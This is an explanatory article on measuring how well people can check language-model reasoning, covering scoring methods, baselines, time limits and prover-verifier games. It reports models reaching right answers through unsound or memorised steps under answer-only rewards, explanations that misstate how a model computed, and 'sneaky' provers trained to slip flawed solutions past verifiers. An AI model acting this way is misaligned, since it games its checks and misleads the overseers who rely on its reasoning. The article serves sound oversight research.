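# How to measure whether humans can verify a model's reasoning

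## What does it mean for a person to verify a model's reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to write new text one word or word fragment at a time. When people ask one a question, they usually get an answer along with a worked solution, an explanation or a summary of the reasoning, and they have to notice any errors in it themselves. Researchers have begun to measure how well people do this. They first have to decide what "checking the reasoning" means, which can be read in three ways even for a very short piece of arithmetic.

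Suppose someone asks how many 12-seat minibuses a group of 40 people needs, and the model writes:

> Step 1. Divide the people by the seats: 40 ÷ 12 = 3.5.
>
> Step 2. A part-filled minibus is still a minibus, so round up.
>
> Answer: 4 minibuses.

The final answer is right, because four minibuses seat 48 people and three seat only 36. But not every step is valid. 40 ÷ 12 is about 3.33, not 3.5, and the error doesn't change the answer only because both numbers round up to 4. The written reasoning can't show whether the model reached its answer this way. The model may have done the division, or it may have recalled the 4 from a near-identical puzzle in its training text and written out a division it didn't use.

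Researchers call a piece of reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *ReFIne* (2025), a method for training models to reason in a more trustworthy way, distinguishes faithfulness from interpretability, which it defines as a clear structure that lets people follow and verify the logic. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) point out in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that reasoning can be accurate and faithful and still leave a reader unable to find an error in it. Legibility, which is whether people can follow and check a text, should therefore be measured on people.

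### Right answers from bad steps

A solution that starts from the facts in the question, leaves no gaps and contains only valid steps cannot end in a wrong answer. But a solution that fails these conditions can still end in a correct one, and *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues ways this happens. The paper studies a small model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This model's score depended only on the final answer.

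Four annotators, with some automated sorting, identified six kinds of flaw in solutions that had correct answers but flawed reasoning. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out that x is zero. There were 22 numerical coincidences, such as "cancelling" the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, 21 general rules inferred from a handful of cases, and 18 convenient assumptions that happened to hold. Another 15 were errors that didn't affect the answer, such as computing x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. The minibus solution is an error of this kind. The remaining 21 were what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, where the correct expression appears after confused or unconnected work.

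To find out where the correct answer in a miracle step comes from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 likeliest answers. The correct answer was on that list for 83% of problems with a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw. Even with 64 guesses, a model would not get many of these problems right by luck, because the answers include three-digit numbers and algebraic expressions. Mang and colleagues think memorised answers are probably part of the explanation.

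A model's score depends on whether the grader checks its reasoning or only its final answer. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, the model trained on final answers alone had 1,024 attempts at each problem. It found a solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems. Its score was about 31 percentage points higher when only the answer had to be right.

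Larger models also reach right answers by unsound reasoning, though it is hard to say how often. Mang and colleagues gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025. Unsound reasoning led to 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. But the team had picked these questions because their small model's correct answers to them all rested on bad reasoning, so we can't infer much about ordinary use from the counts. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a higher range, 50 to 69% of correct answers, across three small models and 10,734 reasoning traces. That figure depends on where the paper sets the cut-off on its own reasoning score, and the models are far from the current frontier. It is safe to conclude only that a right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound.

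### Valid steps that did no work

A model's explanation can be valid at every step and still not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that one computation estimated the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1.

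Anthropic acknowledges that the technique captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts. The model also explained the sum after answering, so the example doesn't show whether steps written before an answer can fail to influence it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by altering the numbers in individual steps and measuring how the model's confidence in its answer changed. Confidence barely changed for more than 30% of the steps that the model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a standard set of mathematics problems.

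Whether checking the written steps is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants the sum of 36 and 59 can check the carrying and confirm that the answer is 95, however the model found it. But they learn very little from the same check about whether the model will get the next sum right, or whether it left out something that affected its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers evidence that reasoning text can omit factors that affected the answer, and that readers are poor at identifying which parts of the text led to which others.

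### What the reader actually sees

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer. A displayed solution is whatever worked solution, summary or explanation the user sees. Lim and colleagues similarly distinguish the trace from the visible form in which a system presents it. The two differ greatly in most commercial products in 2026.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release the raw reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, the company provides only a summary, and only to developers who request one. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise explains that the model generates full thoughts but developers receive only a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and the company's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no thinking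 text unless developers request the summary. A different model writes that summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it, so a person who checks the summary line by line is not checking the answering model's own text.

Not every company works this way. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed seven providers in March 2026. The chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace. (The survey also lists raw traces for developers who use Anthropic's models, which the company's current documentation rules out.)

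Raw traces are also hard to read. OpenAI says they range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models write. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in one, and several complained that it was too long and that they could not trace conclusions back to premises.

Summaries vary a lot in how much a reader can check. Anthropic's example finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It consists of three divisions with remainders and the result, 21, and a reader can confirm each line by hand. OpenAI's example, about the capital of France, names Paris but is mostly about the tone the reply should take, so there is hardly anything to verify except the name of the city.

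A study has to specify which text its raters (the people who judge the answers or the reasoning) saw, because a result about raw reasoning traces may not hold for summaries, or the other way round. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people real traces from DeepSeek R1, which makes its traces available. To compare these with what users of the big commercial systems see, they had GPT-4o-mini summarize the traces. Its summaries are a sensible substitute, but they are not the ones those companies would have displayed.

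### Why human approval matters

People already act on the reasoning that models give them. A programmer merges a change after reading the model's account of what it does, a mathematician accepts a lemma, and a patient or a tenant follows advice because the explanation made sense. Palod and colleagues note that users in health care, education and law must decide whether to trust an answer that comes with no guarantee. Many of those users can follow an explanation but could not produce the answer themselves. Their study recreates this situation by giving high-school graduates problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. *State over Tokens* warns that text which resembles careful deliberation may give people in high-stakes settings more confidence than is warranted.

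Human approval also shapes models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's question. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

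RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, as with the mathematics problems in Mang and colleagues' experiments. A program that checks only the final answer gives the minibus solution full marks despite the bad division. Human judges penalize only the errors they notice, so if the people supplying preferences miss the bad division, the reward model learns that solutions like this one are good, and the language model learns to write more of them. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and how poor a proxy it is for sound reasoning depends in part on how well people check.

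### Ground truth, proxies and validation

Verification accuracy is how well raters' judgements of whether reasoning is correct match the ground truth, a label that researchers establish for each item independently of the rater. Researchers can score this match in several ways, but they first need to choose a label that fits their question. For example, a rater who calls the minibus solution correct agrees with a label based on the final answer but not with one based on the steps.

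Labels for final answers are often easy to get. Palod and colleagues took their labels from the examination, and gave each participant four problems the model had answered correctly and four it had answered incorrectly. Labels for steps take more work. Lim and colleagues put one deliberate error into each of 42 otherwise correct traces and checked every trace by hand, so they knew where each mistake was. Mang and colleagues had to judge errors the model made on its own, and they dropped four problems because the solutions were too hard for their annotators or because the annotators could not be sure they had understood them. No answer key exists for faithfulness, so researchers have to look inside the model or interfere with its text, as Anthropic and Zhao and colleagues did. Both methods give partial results.

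Labels cost effort and raters cost money, and a developer who wants to compare dozens of versions of a model cannot easily run a human study on each. The usual way out is a proxy, a cheaper measurement that stands in for verification accuracy. Four are in common use or an obvious choice:

- readers' ratings of how clear, helpful or convincing a solution is;
- readability formulas, which compute a difficulty score from features such as the length of words and sentences;
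- the length of the text;
- model judges, that is, language models that do the checking in place of a person.

Validating a proxy means showing that it predicts verification accuracy on items and readers that weren't used to tune it. Suppose 20 students check 50 solutions and miss more errors in the long ones. A team then picks the word count that best separates the solutions the students checked well from those they checked badly. This cut-off will fit those 50 solutions because the team chose it to fit them, but it may only reflect a few long solutions that happened to be about a difficult topic. To validate the cut-off, the team has to keep it fixed and test whether it predicts accuracy for new readers on new solutions. The team also has to test it against the outcome of interest, because a word count that predicts whether people judge final answers correctly may be useless for predicting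 whether they find the faulty step.

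## How is verification accuracy scored?

In the simplest kind of study, a rater looks at an item, such as a final answer or a worked solution, and says whether it is correct. Comparing the verdict with the ground truth puts it in one of four cells:

| | Item is correct | Item is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater says "correct" | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| Rater says "incorrect" | false alarm | caught error |

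Researchers usually express the two kinds of mistake as rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect items that raters judge correct, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items in which they report an error. Neither rate measures whether the rater's reasons are right. A rater who rejects a flawed solution because of a step that was fine still gets credit for catching the error, so localisation (naming the faulty step) needs a separate score.

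### Why raw accuracy misleads

Raw accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, 900 of them correct, and three people check them all. Ana accepts everything. Ben rejects 80 of the 100 incorrect solutions, but also 180 of the correct ones. Cora rejects 51 of the incorrect solutions and 45 of the correct ones.

| Rater | Raw accuracy | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
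|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90.0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Ben | 80.0% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Cora | 90.6% | 49% | 5% | 73% |

Ana has caught nothing and scores 90%. Ben has caught four errors in five and scores 10 points less. The reason is the base rate, the share of items that are incorrect:

> raw accuracy = base rate × (1 − false acceptance rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

When 10% of solutions are incorrect, a rater's accuracy on correct solutions counts nine times as much toward raw accuracy as their accuracy on incorrect ones. If half the solutions were incorrect and the three raters were as accurate on each kind as before, their raw accuracies would be 50%, 80% and 73%.

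Those are also their balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct items a rater accepts and the share of incorrect items they reject, so the two shares count equally whatever the base rate. A rater who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin can expect 50%.

The base rate also affects how much someone can rely on a verdict. Ben rejects 260 of the 1,000 solutions, but only 80 of those, or 31%, contain an error. If half the solutions were incorrect and he checked them equally well, 80% of his rejections would be right.

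### Ability to tell right from wrong, and readiness to say "correct"

Ben has a higher balanced accuracy than Cora. But Cora may be just as good at telling sound solutions from unsound ones, and score lower only because she accepts solutions more readily. Signal detection theory can be used to measure that ability separately from the readiness to accept solutions.

The theory assumes that each solution leaves the rater with some impression of how sound it is. Correct solutions leave a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some incorrect solutions seem sounder than some correct ones. The rater accepts a solution if the impression passes a threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of correct and incorrect solutions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages.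 Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which in terms of this table are:

> d′ = z(A) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ × [z(A) + z(F)]

A is the share of correct items the rater accepts (one minus the false alarm rate), and F is the false acceptance rate. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

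For Ben, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. For Cora, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.49) is −0.03, which gives a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −0.81. By this measure they are equally able, and Cora's negative c means she is more inclined to say "correct". Which of them is the better checker depends on whether a missed error is worse than an unnecessary second look.

Papers differ in what they count as the signal. Here, the signal is a correct solution. If researchers treat the error as the signal, d′ stays the same and c changes sign. In signal detection papers, a "false alarm" is any "yes" without a signal, which here is a false acceptance. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas to study when language models decide to act, and there a positive c means caution about acting.

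Low sensitivity and a shifted criterion need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually their criterion has changed but they can still detect faults as well as before, so a remedy meant to restore sensitivity would fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring an AI system as a detection task. It lists poorly designed interfaces, too little viewing time and gaps in training among the things that stop people from noticing warning signs.

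*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used these measures to test whether analysts had become better at telling AI-generated images from real ones or had just learned to say "AI" more often. Their accuracy improved after a training session, but the session had shown them 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have biased their answers. d′ rose by 0.36 (p = .003), while c moved by only 0.12 towards saying "AI", a shift that chance could easily explain (p = .230). Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from better discrimination.

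Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the criterion only if impressions of correct and incorrect items both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Researchers can't test this assumption with yes-or-no verdicts. They need graded answers, such as confidence ratings, to plot how the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect items change together as the threshold moves.

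Having few items also causes problems. If a rater accepts all four correct items they see, A is 1 and z is infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to the number of accepted items and 1 to the total, which turns four out of four into 90%. Another is to pool several people's verdicts, but Stanislaw and Todorov advise this only when the people have similar ability and similar criteria. Otherwise pooling can lower d′. Ben and Cora's average rates, 87.5% and 34.5%, give a d′ of 1.55, which is lower than either has alone.

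### Do reasoning traces inform readers or only persuade them?

The choice of score changes the conclusion of the study by Palod and colleagues. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to eight entrance-examination problems from JEE-Bench, a collection of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

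The team randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the question and the answer ("solution only"). The other groups also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. To check this, we calculated the last two columns below from their published acceptance rates, pooled over participants.

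| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

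On these figures, the trace helped as much as the arguments for and against. People who saw the trace accepted correct answers 15 percentage points more often than the group that saw no reasoning, and accepted wrong answers about as often. If the trace had only persuaded people, they would have accepted more wrong answers too. People who saw the summary did better on both correct and wrong answers than those who saw the answer alone, but the paper says only the arguments for and against achieved this.

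A d′ of 0.57 is still poor. Under the theory's assumptions, a person with that score who saw a correct and an incorrect answer side by side would pick the correct one about 66% of the time. A person with a d′ of 0.16 would pick it about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The trace and the two-sided arguments differ mainly in the criterion, which is how readily people accept an answer. People who saw the two-sided arguments were about as ready to accept an answer as people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the trace were readier. Someone who mostly fears accepting wrong answers could reasonably prefer the two-sided arguments, because the false acceptance rate was 7 points lower. That is a reason to prefer stricter readers, but it doesn't show that the trace failed to inform people.

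The paper also reports precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, its name for the share of correct answers that participants accept. When half the answers are wrong, these give the false acceptance rate:

> false acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the trace this is 0.760 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone and 47% for the arguments for and against, and the d′ values become 0.57, 0.19 and 0.54. These figures, again our own, differ slightly from those in the table because the paper's two sets of results don't quite match, apparently by a participant or two, but the conclusion is the same.

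#### What "false trust" measures

The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is one minus precision. This is something a user would want to know, but it depends on the base rate:

> false trust = base rate × F ÷ [base rate × F + (1 − base rate) × A]

False trust among people who saw the trace was 41.9%. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and they had accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been 7.4%. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust equal to the share of answers that are wrong, regardless of what they read.

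Every condition in this study had the same base rate of correct answers, so changing that rate would not change the order of the conditions. But the percentages don't apply to ordinary use or to a study with a different mix of correct and incorrect answers. Palod and colleagues chose an even mix because people who trust a nearly perfect model are almost always right, which makes every explanation look good.

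By the paper's own definition, false trust was highest when participants saw no explanation, although its introduction says that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with that baseline. A footnote acknowledges the high baseline and suggests that people with limited knowledge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation.

Other summary scores rank the conditions differently again. The trace ranks first on F1, which weights precision and recall equally. The arguments for and against rank first on F0.5, which gives precision more weight, and the trace ranks third. Raw accuracy ties them at about 60%. Readers can work out any of these scores if a paper gives the two acceptance rates and the number of judgements behind them.

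#### How certain are the differences?

All of these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate is 44.3% to 63.4% with the trace and 37.2% to 56.8% with the arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, and found practically no difference in accuracy between these two conditions (odds ratio 1.01, p = .933) and no clear difference in how often people accepted wrong answers (p = .139). The paper reports no test of the trace against the answer alone.

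Even the advantage of the two-sided arguments over the answer alone is uncertain. It is significant in the statistical model (p = .032), but comparing the two accuracies directly gives a gain of 7.3 points with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

The d′ values are no more certain. If we treat every judgement as independent, the trace's advantage over the answer alone is 0.41, with a rough 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.9, and the interval for two-sided arguments is almost the same. The gap of 0.20 in the criterion could also be chance. The judgements aren't fully independent, because each participant judged four problems that everyone saw and four drawn at random, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so half of all judgements of wrong answers concern the same two problems. The study therefore can't establish that traces help, and it doesn't support the claim that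 they help less than two-sided arguments.

### Why a study needs a baseline condition

Accuracy of 60% with a reasoning trace could mean that the trace helped, did nothing or did harm. To find out which, researchers need to know how accurately similar people judge the same answers without the trace. In Palod and colleagues' study, this baseline was 53%, close to chance, because the team had picked problems that participants were unlikely to solve.

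*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small human study on competition mathematics. Undergraduates were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Without the answer-only result, the 80.9% would look like evidence that the reasoning helped.

The right baseline also depends on the reader. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve it. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those who also saw the trace. Among people who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Palod and colleagues don't report how many judgements each figure is based on, so the apparent harm to knowledgeable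 readers may be noise. The pattern makes sense, though, because someone who already knows the answer has little to gain from a long trace.

A baseline is most useful when researchers randomly assign who sees the reasoning. If the same person judges an item first without the reasoning and then with it, they may remember their first verdict and stick to it. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by never showing a participant the same problem both with and without the reasoning.

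### The balanced verifiability score

Zhu and colleagues build the baseline into their score, v_bal (balanced verifiability). The score is meant to measure whether a justification (the reasoning or explanation a user sees) helps a rater judge the answer.

Each answer needs two verdicts, one from a rater who sees only the question and answer, and one from a rater who also sees the justification. The two raters can be the same person or model, but they don't have to be. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the baseline verdict accepted it. Within each cell they compute the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification, and v_bal is the plain average of the four shares:

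> v_bal = ¼ × (v_TP + v_FN + v_FP + v_TN)

The table explains the labels and shows what two unhelpful habits would score.

| Cell | Answer | Baseline verdict | Score if the rater accepts everything | Score if the rater repeats the baseline verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP (true positive) | right | accept | 1 | 1 |
| FN (false negative) | right | reject | 1 | 0 |
| FP (false positive) | wrong | accept | 0 | 0 |
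| TN (true negative) | wrong | reject | 0 | 1 |
| v_bal | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the time, because the two cells with wrong answers carry half the weight. A rater who repeats the baseline verdict also scores 0.5, however accurate that verdict was, as does any rater whose second verdict depends only on the baseline verdict. If they accept a share p of the answers that the baseline verdict accepted and a share q of those it rejected, the four cells score p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, which average 0.5. To score higher, the rater has to separate right answers from wrong ones among answers that got the same baseline verdict.

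A single average can hide low accuracy in one cell. Zhu and colleagues had other language models judge the solutions that Tulu 3.1, a small open model, wrote for grade-school arithmetic problems. The fully trained version got a v_bal of 0.839. The raters judged 97% of the answers in the TP cell correctly, but only 66% in the FP cell, where the answer is wrong but looked right without the justification. Those are the answers for which a reader most needs the justification to reveal the error.

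Equal weights also make the score unstable when a model is very accurate. A model that is right 98% of the time gives four wrong answers to 200 questions. Those four answers determine the two cells that make up half of v_bal. If all four fall in the same cell, the other is empty and v_bal is undefined.

#### Regression to the mean

Sorting the answers by a single baseline verdict causes a more serious problem, regression to the mean. Raters are inconsistent, so some of their verdicts are right or wrong by chance. Even if nothing has changed, a rater will probably do better the second time on the answers they first misjudged and worse on the ones they first got right.

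A rater who has a 70% chance of judging any answer correctly each time they see it would score 0.7 in all four cells, and on v_bal, even if the justification were a blank page. In the FP and FN cells, their first verdict is wrong by definition and their second is right 70% of the time, so the blank page seems to have corrected their errors. In the TP and TN cells, their accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, so the blank page seems to have misled them.

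The blank page would have scored 0.5 if the rater had repeated their first verdicts. A v_bal above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a justification helped, because part of the score can come from the rater's own ability. How much does depends on how consistent the rater is. This can happen with the procedure Zhu and colleagues settled on for model raters. The rater reasons about the answer in up to 256 tokens before giving the baseline verdict but gives the verdict with the justification immediately, so the two can differ for reasons unrelated to the justification.

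Some comparisons avoid this problem. When Zhu and colleagues rewrite a justification but keep the answer, the baseline verdicts and the cells stay the same, so the rater's inconsistency should add the same amount to both scores. Comparing two different models is riskier because both the answers and the cells differ.

With human raters, researchers could collect two separate sets of baseline verdicts, use one to sort the answers, and score the other as if it came from people who saw the justification. In the blank-page example, the second baseline and the blank page would both score 0.7, so the difference between them would correctly be zero.

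## What does a time limit measure?

Anyone who can divide 40 by 12 can check the minibus answer without reading the model's solution. If people can solve the problem and have unlimited time, the group that sees the reasoning and the baseline group will both judge almost every answer correctly, so we can't learn anything about the reasoning by comparing them. Many studies therefore limit the time. People who can't work out the answer before time runs out have to rely on the reasoning they are shown, so if they do better than the baseline group, the reasoning must have helped.

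A time limit can greatly reduce accuracy. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) collected four-option multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Readers with no time limit were right 91.2% of the time. Readers who saw the question first and then had 45 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords were right 48.2% of the time.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used passages from this collection to test whether arguments help people who don't have time to read a whole passage. Freelance writers read the passage and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, supporting their case with short quotations. Then 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. On the questions whose wrong answer had passed both of the team's tests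 of how tempting it was, about half the total, judges scored 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The quotations seem to have helped, but the arguments added nothing. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, found that a second round, in which the writers rebutted each other, made no difference either.

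### One limit gives one point on a curve

People make more mistakes when they decide faster. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews a century of research on it. In the leading models, a person gathers evidence until it passes a threshold and then decides. A lower threshold gives quicker decisions based on less evidence.

If researchers plot accuracy against time, they usually get a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. Three numbers describe it. The intercept is the time a person needs before they do better than chance, the rate is how fast accuracy then improves, and the asymptote is the accuracy they would reach with unlimited time. A common formula, for times after the intercept, is:

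> accuracy = chance + (asymptote − chance) × (1 − e^(−rate × (time − intercept)))

Suppose one model writes short solutions that skip steps, and another writes long ones that leave nothing out. Readers of the short solutions start to beat chance after 10 seconds and improve quickly (a rate of 0.05 per second), but never get past 80% because the missing steps hide some errors. Readers of the long solutions need 25 seconds to get going and improve slowly (0.02 per second), but would eventually reach 95%. The formula gives these accuracies:

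| Time limit | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 69% | 54% |
| 45 seconds | 75% | 65% |
| 90 seconds | 79% | 83% |
| 180 seconds | 80% | 93% |

A study with a 45-second limit would find the short solutions easier to check, one with a 3-minute limit would find the opposite, and each result would be correct for its own limit. Heitz calls performance at a single setting "only a snapshot" and says researchers need at least three deadlines to describe the curve. They should also shuffle the order of the deadlines so that they can separate the effect of extra time from the effect of practice.

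Most of this research is about decisions that take less than a second, such as naming the middle letter in a row of five. When checking a solution, by contrast, a rater may be no better than chance until they reach the faulty line, and then suddenly be certain. The curve of accuracy against time may therefore have a different shape, but a single time limit would still show only one point on it.

A deadline can also change how people decide. The best strategy is to require less and less evidence as time runs out, even though this lowers accuracy somewhat (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014, *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*). A rater who follows this strategy will accept or reject a solution in the last few seconds on evidence they would otherwise have found too weak.

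### Prover-verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a 45-second limit to test a way of training models to write solutions that are easy to check. The study, done at OpenAI, used grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old.

The method is a game in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Kirchner and colleagues chose a weak verifier to stand in for a person checking the work of a more capable model.

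In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mix of solutions written by provers from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the verifier in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it is instructed to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it should still get the solution past the verifier. A solution earns a reward only if it fits the role and the verifier rates it as more convincing than the average solution to that problem. In the next round, the verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

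In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a sneaky solution from the third round that multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna, then 15 by 5 to get 75 for her father. The arithmetic is correct, but the first step multiplies by 5 instead of 3.

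Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if two conditions hold. Write v(x, z) for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution z to a problem x:

Completeness means that for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1. Soundness means that for every problem x and every prover s of the same kind, v(x, s(x)) = 0 whenever s(x) is incorrect.

A verifier can achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real models don't meet that assumption, so the team looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier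 that is hard for sneaky provers to fool.

The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, but one as large as the prover did not. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training was unstable and the prover wrote poor solutions.

### The 45-second study

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model are also easier for people to check. They recruited 75 raters and collected 15,983 judgements. Raters had 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false, without paper, a calculator or the internet. The solutions came from the model before either kind of training, from the helpful prover after each round, and from two stages of a comparison model trained only to get the right final answer.

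Each rater saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each source, so differences in how often the models were right didn't affect the scores. Raters got no feedback and worked for at most four hours, to limit the effects of learning and fatigue. The team removed four raters whose scores it could not distinguish from guessing. With just over 200 judgements per person, that probably means scores below about 57%. Removing them raises the overall accuracy but shouldn't favour one model over another, because everyone saw every source.

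Training for correctness alone made solutions harder to judge. Raters were slower and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as on the less optimised solutions. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve. The solutions had become longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

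Raters became faster and more accurate over the rounds of the prover-verifier game. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as solutions the model wrote before training. The game therefore preserved legibility while the model got better at maths, but didn't make its solutions easier to check than before training.

The helpful prover also gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model, and try to avoid the tax by training a separate model to rewrite finished solutions. Kirchner and colleagues' comparison may exaggerate the tax, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same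 text. They also acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when that model was less accurate but easier to follow.

### Did the study measure legibility?

Kirchner and colleagues asked raters to evaluate "the validity of the whole solution" but scored them on whether the final answer was right, so a rater who rejected the minibus solution for its bad division would have been marked wrong. This could matter most for the model trained only on correctness. Mang and colleagues found that a small model trained that way often reached right answers through unsound reasoning, so some of the raters' extra "errors" may have been valid objections. These would count as false alarms, but Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not the false alarm rate.

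The sample item in the instructions shows that raters can face fine judgements. The task is to find the combined weight of five animals and a container, and the solution contains the line "since the pink frog is a green toad", when in the problem the two only weigh the same. The final answer, 260 pounds, is correct, and raters were told to be lenient about language, so presumably they should mark the solution true, though a strict reader with 45 seconds might not.

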